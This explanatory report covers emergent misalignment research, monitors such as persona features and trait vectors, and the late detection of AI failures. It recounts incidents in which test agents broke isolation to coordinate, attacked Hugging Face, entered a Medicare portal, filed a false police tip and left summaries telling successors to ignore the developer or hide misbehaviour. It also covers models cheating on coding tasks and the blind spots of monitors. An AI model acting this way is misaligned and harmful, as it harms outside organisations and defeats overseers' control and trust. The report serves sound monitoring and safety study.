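*Emergent misalignment* is closer to a change like sycophancy than the ability to continue sequences is. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues then got the same effect from bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

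*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports emergent misalignment after training on incorrect advice in many other fields. When the researchers asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect appeared only once the share of bad training examples was high enough. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions in sets of 6,000. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad, and with code, when 75% were. At the lower shares they tested, the model scored 0% on the misalignment test, so a developer relying on that test would have seen no trend to extrapolate.

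The change to misaligned behaviour comes late in a training run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models from four families through 40 steps of training on insecure code and tested them every five steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the last safe snapshot typically fell between steps 8 and 24, and by then the models had on average done 93% of their learning on the intended task. A developer could therefore stop early and lose little. The coding score alone wouldn't show when to stop, because it is much the same just before and just after the change.

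Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found that susceptibility varied widely, with no clear relation to model size. It also found that a low overall rate of misalignment could hide large shifts in particular behaviours, such as deception. A warning signal checked only against the overall rate may therefore look like a false alarm even when one of these behaviours has changed.

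### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for what had changed. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and measured how active each feature was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen.
3. They took the top 1,000 and *steered* with each one, adding it to the original model's activity to see whether the model became misaligned. They also subtracted the strongest features from misaligned models to see whether those recovered.
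4. They read the texts that activated the strongest features, to work out what each one represented.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the altered versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable features in four open models, where steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Such features help cause misalignment, at least when researchers manipulate them directly.

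The toxic persona's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned behaviour appeared only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

The activity rose at a lower proportion of bad data than misalignment did, but this doesn't mean it rises earlier in time. The model trained on 5% bad data had finished training and still passed the test, and nothing suggests that it would have become misaligned later. Its raised activity was a sign that a similar dataset with more errors would cause trouble. This is useful to a developer about to collect more data from the same source, but it doesn't show what proportion of errors would be too high.

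In another experiment, models trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active in them. Broader tests showed that these models had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity therefore reflected a problem that already existed but did not show up on the main test.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was easy, because they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, a grader could readily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short. When they ranked features without using the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100, but someone would then have had to recognise it as dangerous.

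### Persona vectors and the question of timing

Anthropic's *persona vectors* are a simpler tool. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts with a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers record a model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, average each group, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. If the activity were two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the persona vector would be (2, 0). If an update then changed the model's average activity on neutral prompts from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2), that activity would have moved a quarter of the vector's length towards the trait.

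In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether measurable signals appear before behaviour changes. They built vectors for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran each model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its activity had moved along each vector. A program fitted on earlier training runs used these seven numbers to predict the rate of misalignment, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

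On three new datasets, the monitor missed four of 217 dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones. A comparison detector built from a single persona vector for evil missed eight dangerous snapshots but wrongly flagged 64 safe ones, about a quarter. A detector based on training loss missed nearly half of the dangerous snapshots.

But the monitor seldom gave advance notice. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test crossed its threshold in four, at the same snapshot in 16 and later in four, so the median lead was zero. Snapshots were ten steps apart, so the comparison can't detect a shorter lead. All five snapshots counted as false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so a few may have been early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly for deciding when to run the behavioural tests, which take more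 resources.

The researchers also checked that the measure responded to more than training in general. Using the same questions about extreme sports, they trained one set of models on dangerous answers and another on harmless ones. The harmless training moved one model's activity 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but no model trained on harmless answers exceeded a misalignment rate of 0.5%. The size of the movement alone might have misled a monitor, but the pattern across the seven traits still separated the two groups.

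### From an experiment to a deployed system

The evidence for a true warning is strongest for Howe's circuit measure, because he fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. In one series of experiments, the toxic persona changed at a lower dose than the behaviour did. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor did well on new data but mostly changed at the same time as the behaviour. In the honey-bee study, the rising variance looked like a warning only to someone who already knew which hives had collapsed. None of these experiments followed an AI system in public use.

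For a model update, a signal that moves when the behaviour does could still be early enough, because a developer can measure it before release. In April 2025, OpenAI could in principle have compared the new GPT-4o's activity along a sycophancy vector with that of earlier versions. It is uncertain whether this would have revealed the change. Nghiem and colleagues included sycophancy among their seven traits, but tested the monitor against malicious answers, not flattery.

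False alarms matter more in a company than in a laboratory. Suppose a provider makes 20 updates a year, one of them harmful, and the error rates for snapshots also hold for whole updates. The single evil vector would then wrongly flag about five good updates a year, and the seven-trait monitor about one every two or three years. After four or five false alarms, a team might well ignore a correct one and release the harmful update.

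The seven-trait monitor would probably do worse in practice, because providers keep changing their models and training methods. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous snapshot. Refitting it to that model cut the share missed to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting didn't make it reliable on those. To keep such a monitor working, a provider would have to refit it before every major release, using copies of the new model deliberately trained to be misaligned.

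## How late past changes were found, and whether tests before release could have shown them

Companies have so far learned of most changes from complaints, security alerts and searches of old records, rather than from signals inside the model. They have published enough dates for about a dozen recent cases to show how long detection took. Some of these changes affected products already in use. Others involved AI agents that a company was still training or testing, and affected outsiders who had never chosen to deal with an AI system.

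### Changes in products people were using

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse. The model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent some requests to machines set up for much longer texts.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.
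- A change to the way Claude picks its next token, made at about the same time, set off a hidden bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the chips). Claude then sometimes dropped the most probable token.

A routine change made the misrouting far more common. At first, 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share reached 16%. An even larger share of Claude Code users was affected, with about 30% of those who sent requests during this period having at least one message misrouted. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too.

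Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the causes, and Anthropic published its full account five days later.

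In a similar case in spring 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had done things and repeated itself. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which, together with other prompt changes, worsened the code Claude wrote.

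Each change reached different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that other users felt Anthropic had pretended nothing was wrong.

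Chauvin and colleagues count three occasions in 2025 when an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a bad update. In February, the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and in July it posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours.

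The table leaves out the February case because it is unclear when that prompt went live. Where the company gives no date for finding the cause, the table gives the date of the fix, marked "by".

| Change | Began | First outside sign | Developer found the cause | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | Early Aug | By 4 Sept | 17 Sept |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 Aug 2025 | Not dated separately | By 2 Sept | 17 Sept |
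| Claude, dropped tokens | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | Not dated separately | By 4 Sept | 17 Sept |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Deliberate change, reversed 7 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | By 10 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | By 20 April | 23 April |
| Grok, May prompt | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | Not stated | 15 May |
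| Grok, July prompt | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | 12 July |

User complaints prompted the investigation in nearly every case. People noticed Grok's faults within about a day because its replies were public and bizarre. The misrouting lasted about 30 days, and the lower reasoning setting lasted 34. Both made answers somewhat worse for some people some of the time, and a programmer who gets a poor answer may well blame their question rather than the model.

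### Agents in training and tests

An agent that a company is training or testing has no customers to complain about it. Four cases from 2026 show what happened instead:

| Case | Began | First outside sign | Developer found it | Made public | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a dormant wiki | 24 May | 2 June | Probably by 21 June | 4 Sept | A moderator of the wiki |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 July | By 13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
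| Access to Medicare portal | 19 June | None known | By 12 Aug | 24 Sept | OpenAI |
| False police tip | 18 July | None known | Late Sept | 9 Oct | Anthropic |

The wiki was a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted there roughly 17,000 times, under more than 3,700 names. According to Willison's day-by-day account, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Two weeks later the agents began a burst of about 13,000 edits in a week. Even a simple count of edits would have revealed this change at once, but a volunteer removing spam had no reason to suspect an AI company's training run.

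Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a final burst in early July. The independent researchers who later reported the case infer that OpenAI staff had found the posts and shut the agents down, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company acknowledged the episode only after Reuters had reported it and did not say when it had learned of it. OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already described in its research publications.

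The attack on Hugging Face prompted the researchers to search the internet for traces of agents, which is how they found the wiki. Volunteers joined the search once the report was out, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them finding more sites within days.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring detected an intrusion. A language model sorts the company's security signals to separate real threats from daily noise, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' first action to 9 July and their last to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network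 access.

OpenAI could have known sooner, since *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. An alert about unusual use of credentials led to an investigation on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face's announcement.

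OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably a little generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. The estimate would also be more useful if OpenAI reported how often the monitors raise false alarms.

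The Medicare case took longer. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back over billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the agent's first access according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and its email then went unread for a day and a half.

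Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian government systems failed to detect the breach and that the prime minister promised to investigate why. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents.

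The false tip was a much smaller incident. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that on 18 July a Claude model in an automated test sent the Philadelphia police a message about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. Anthropic discovered the message in late September and told the police in the week of its public report, 83 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable. Police can check little about a form submitted without a name or contact details.

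Both companies found these last two incidents only by going back through old records. The recorded delays leave out changes that nobody has found yet, so typical delays are probably longer.

### A change that no single agent shows

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of what happened in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a shared message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message, and in five days the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

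These numbers are approximate because the investigators spent only six days on site, OpenAI set the scope, and there was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The 700 were 58% of the agents on the board, but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Someone who inspected a few of those at random would probably have found all of them working alone.

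A deeper flaw in testing agents one at a time is that the results may not hold once the agents interact. Suppose a tester gives the same task to 1,000 agents separately and none of them attacks anything. The usual calculation puts the rate of attacks below 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but only for agents working alone. Once agents can read one another's messages, what each one does depends on what the others have done. METR found that agents reached milestones together that none could have reached separately. Ashery and colleagues saw a mild version of this when agents that had no preference between two letters on their own nearly always chose the same one as a group.

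For the same reason, the 700 attackers are statistically closer to a single event than to 700 independent pieces of evidence. They were all on one board, and a second run might have produced no attackers or twice as many. To learn how often such attacks happen, a developer has to test many groups. If 5% of groups would turn to an attack, testing 20 separate groups would give a 64% chance of seeing at least one do so, while testing one group would give a 5% chance, however many agents it contained.

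A monitor for this kind of change has to measure the agents as a group. Agents that are meant to be isolated should exchange no messages, so even a few should trigger an alarm. OpenAI later searched its records and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. This suggests that OpenAI could have seen the change building up.

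### Why a small test misses a rare failure

Even a realistic test of a single system is usually too small to show a rare failure. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous advice in any conversation. The chance of seeing this at least once in a test of 10,000 prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In 10 million conversations, which a popular chatbot may have in a day, it will happen about ten times. The developer would need to test about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure before release.

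If 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, there is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating how likely the model was to fail on each prompt, where an ordinary test records only whether it failed. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in the answer, even if the model never produces that answer during the test. Most prompts have a negligible chance of producing it, and the risk at scale comes from a few prompts with an unusually high chance.

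The forecast uses those extremes. Let p be the highest failure probability among n prompts. As n grows, p tends to rise, because a larger set is more likely to include a very bad prompt. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that −log p falls as a power of n. Plotting −log p against n on logarithmic scales therefore gives a straight line, which a developer can extend to larger n.

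As a made-up example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the dangerous answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of one in a million. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −9 to −6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is −4, or one in 10,000, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −1.8, or about 1.7%, for the worst of a million. The test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures, but someone among a million users would probably type a prompt that gets the dangerous answer about once in every 60 times it is run.

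Jones and colleagues tried this on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. Their forecasts could predict when such behaviour would appear as the number of queries grew by up to a thousandfold. This is the most promising answer to the problem of rare failures, but it requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance and to test with the same mix of prompts that real users send. If users start to make a new kind of request, the forecast based on the old prompts no longer applies.

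### Making tests resemble use

The obvious way to meet the second condition is to build tests from real conversations. After GPT-4o's problems with sycophancy, OpenAI tested for it using conversations representative of those in ChatGPT. GPT-5 improved nearly as much on this test as it did in real traffic, though by then OpenAI had identified the problem and trained against it.

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a more general version. They remove the last reply from a past ChatGPT conversation, have a new model write its own, and use a judge model to examine the result. The method showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser to do a sum and behaved as if it had searched the web, which few people would have thought to test for. This happened because a mistake in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. Realistic conversations also help because models can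 sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave better than they do in use.

Testing a new model on past conversations still has gaps. The earlier turns contain the old model's replies, so the test can't show how a conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. No user acts on the new reply, so the test can't find harms that appear only after someone follows the advice. It also misses uses that begin after the conversations were collected.

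A realistic test also needs to run the model with the software it will be used with. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model breaks into computer systems during this kind of security test. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. A test can therefore badly overstate the risk for customers if it uses the bare model, or badly understate the risk in the company's own research if it uses the finished product.

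Small differences of this kind hid the Claude Code bug from Anthropic's staff. Many of them were using a version with features under test, and two unrelated experiments kept them from reproducing what customers saw. One experiment changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

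### Which changes a better test could have caught

The instruction to keep answers short is the clearest case for better testing, because a test Anthropic ran later would have caught the problem. Several weeks of internal trials had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They immediately withdrew the instruction. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every prompt change.

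A test could also have found the stray characters. Software can easily check whether an answer to an English question contains Thai script, and Anthropic has added such a check to its release process. To find the bug that lost the reasoning, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it over several turns. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging for future reviews, but Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug.

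The lower reasoning setting was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which the company thought was a good trade-off, but users disagreed. More tests of the same sort would have produced the same figures, so Anthropic could have learned what users preferred only by asking them or by trying the setting on some of them first. Even that might not have been enough, since users in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o preferred the version that OpenAI later had to withdraw.

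No test before release could have shown the misrouting, which began on live servers and grew when traffic moved between them. Monitoring could have, but how soon would depend on which requests the operator graded. Suppose a normal request fails 10% of the time and a misrouted one 20%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%, too small a change to detect in a daily sample of 10,000. At the peak of 16%, the overall rate would be 11.6%, a rise more than five times the usual chance variation in such a sample. An operator watching the overall rate would have noticed the fault at the end of August, about when Anthropic did. An operator who graded about 200 short requests from each type of server and compared the failure rates could have found it in the first week.

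Detecting the compiler bug also required tests on the live system, because the bug depended on how many requests a chip was processing together and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic has decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production servers, which might catch both faults.

The easiest safeguard for Grok would have been to monitor its system prompt rather than the model. xAI knew what the prompt was supposed to contain, so a program could have compared the text Grok actually received with an approved copy and raised an alarm at any difference. Testing before release helps only if every change has to go through it, and an employee who can edit the live prompt directly can bypass it.

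The four agent cases happened during training and testing, so a later test could not have prevented them. A trial with many groups of agents might have warned OpenAI about the kind of cooperation seen in July. For the other cases, the companies needed to monitor their experiments while the experiments were running. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August and Anthropic found the false tip in September, both from records that had existed since the day of each incident.

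## Who can see a change, and who must act on it

In the Medicare and police cases, the company responsible held the records it needed. For many other changes, several organisations each hold part of the evidence. Suppose a school uses an AI tutor that runs on a developer's model, and an update makes the model quicker to give answers away. Pupils finish more homework and like the tutor better, but three months later they do worse in their exams. The developer could see that the replies had changed, but doesn't have the exam results. The school has the results but doesn't know about the update. The pupils know only that their homework has become easier.

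The table shows what each party can normally see. A *deployer* is an organisation, like the school, that uses a model in its own work or service.

| Party | Has access to | Can detect | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations on its own service, model internals, update records | A new version that praises users more often | Worse exam results among pupils who use it |
| Deployer | Outcomes in its own setting | More mistakes in the letters its staff send | The same fault at other organisations |
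| User | Their own sessions | A chatbot that stops obeying an instruction it used to obey | A small rise in how often it sides with users |
| Outside researcher | Replies from endpoints, traces on public websites | A different model behind the same endpoint | A change in what people confide in private |
| Government | Reports from companies and the public | The same kind of incident at several companies | A change that no company has noticed or reported |

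Sharing data would close some of these gaps. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same model to summarise patient records, and each normally finds about five serious errors a month. After an update, each finds about seven. A count of five typically varies by about two by chance, so the rise wouldn't stand out at any one hospital. If the hospitals pooled their counts, they would see monthly errors rise from 100 to 140. That increase of 40 is four times the pooled count's usual variation of about 10.

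### What practitioners told NIST

Hospitals and companies rarely pool data like this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' explanations for NIST, the US government's standards agency, which published the results as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They count over 250 participants, though the attendance figures they list add up to 216. They sort monitoring into six categories:

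- *Functionality*: whether the system still works as intended.
- *Operations*: whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure.
- *Human factors*: how people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality.
- *Security*: where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- *Compliance*: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- *Large-scale impacts*: whether its wider effects are good for people.

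Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Sycophancy belongs mainly in this category, as does one participant's question about how to document the way people change their behaviour through using these systems. Rao and colleagues leave out broader economic trends, so their work offers little on changes like the employment gap among young workers.

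Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring a deployed system, and many were unsure what to measure. Each database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Another didn't know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Companies that want to share information may be unable to, because activity logs can contain personal data that they can't legally pass on without consent, and their promises to business customers may also rule out sharing.

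Many companies have little reason to look for failures or report them. Participants said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that nobody rewards a company for reporting its incidents. A company that publishes its failures can expect bad press and perhaps lawsuits, which a competitor can avoid by not looking for failures.

The workshops produced only questions about how often to monitor, including whether "continuous" really means continuous. An operator could start by deciding how much harm it is prepared to accept. If a fault would affect one conversation in 1,000 and the service handles 100,000 a day, the fault could affect 700 conversations between weekly checks, or 100 between daily checks.

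One participant also said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly, and another asked who could act on it. These remarks come from the organisers' notes and don't show how common each problem is. But OpenAI faced the reporting problem a year later, when it had to decide whether thousands of agent posts on a dormant wiki were a security incident.

### Developers or outsiders

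The first argument for leaving monitoring to developers is that they have access that outsiders lack. An agent on a long task writes itself summaries so it can resume the work later. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes 27 summaries in which an unreleased OpenAI model added instructions unrelated to the task. In one, the model told its next instance to ignore messages from the developer. Testing a public endpoint would not have revealed these instructions.

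OpenAI could also measure how often a related problem occurred, in which summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. This affected 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% in the training of GPT-6 Astra.

A developer can act quickly on a problem it finds, because it can stop a training run or withdraw a version itself. Finding the problem can take longer. OpenAI dates the case of the 27 summaries to 18 July 2026 and discovered it on 9 August, 22 days later. In another case, OpenAI took ten days to discover that a model had searched public code repositories for exposed access keys and found one that worked.

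Privacy is another reason for the developer to look for changes, because it already stores the conversations and can search them without giving them to anyone else. Even so, Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers' search for the misrouting fault in 2025.

The case for outside monitoring rests on companies having disclosed incidents late or not at all. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them publicly. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI also knew about the wiki and didn't disclose it, partly because it didn't regard the episode as a security incident. That may have been an honest judgement, but OpenAI was judging its own conduct, and nobody else could check the decision until independent researchers found the posts.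 According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported such incidents months after they happened.

Outsiders can also compare companies. If one developer finds concealment in 1% of its agents' summaries and another finds it in 2%, the difference may come from their judge models. An outsider who applies the same judge to both can rule this out. Gao and colleagues similarly ran one test on endpoints from nine companies.

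Developers will have to do most of the detection, because no outsider can search billions of agent runs. METR's investigators had inside access to OpenAI, but only for a few days and within limits OpenAI set. An outside evaluator with a permanent place in the company could draw its own random samples, under the same privacy rules as the staff, and check which findings the company had left unpublished.

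### What the law requires

Most duties now in force concern incidents, such as a break-in or an injury. A slow change in how a chatbot talks to people seldom has a date or an identifiable victim.

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty suited to detecting slow changes. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must carry out *post-market monitoring*: collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so the duty has little practical effect yet, and it would mostly not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

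Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that helps them show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025, and OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. After becoming aware of an incident, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

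GPT-4o's flattery would not have triggered either deadline by itself. If a user had been seriously harmed and OpenAI had linked the harm to the model, OpenAI might have had to report it, but the change in behaviour could have been months old by then. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories either.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under the code and California law. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Its staff then judge how severe the incident is and whether any law requires a report. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

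Of the framework's four risk categories, harmful manipulation is closest to sycophancy. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may be a better safeguard against manipulation than testing before release. But OpenAI defines the category as *strategic* distortion of people's behaviour, such as a campaign to influence an election. Nobody planned GPT-4o's flattery, so it would probably fall outside this definition.

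California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Press accounts differ on which incidents count. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says the law requires reports only for physical harm, whereas Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, lists deceptive behaviour by a model among the reportable incidents.

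The statute partly supports each account. Most of its categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that tells its next instance to ignore the developer might come close to this category, but one that flatters users does not. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who disclose serious risks. This could help when staff notice a change before it shows up in measurements, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025, but only if the risk is grave enough.

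The newest requirement comes from the United States and is much vaguer. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that on 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately" and to repair any harm. The Force's statement calls this "not optional" but doesn't define an incident or name a penalty.

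The occasion was a set of incidents that Anthropic had found in its records in late September. In one, a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department processed. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times, but the White House treated them as a matter of national security. Evidently, an act that looks harmless can trigger this requirement if it involves someone else's systems. A gradual change in a chatbot's manner probably would not trigger it.

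The deadlines in Europe and California start when a company learns of an incident, not when the incident begins. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have shortened the total delay only from 83 days to 69, because OpenAI spent most of that time finding the breach. A stricter deadline also does not help when a company monitors too little to discover its incidents. For slow changes, a duty to monitor would achieve more than a shorter deadline.

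### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's voluntary rules cover more kinds of behaviour than these laws do. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September 2026, together with six reports on cases such as the 27 summaries. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains the procedure:

1. Any employee can flag behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.
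2. The safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it.
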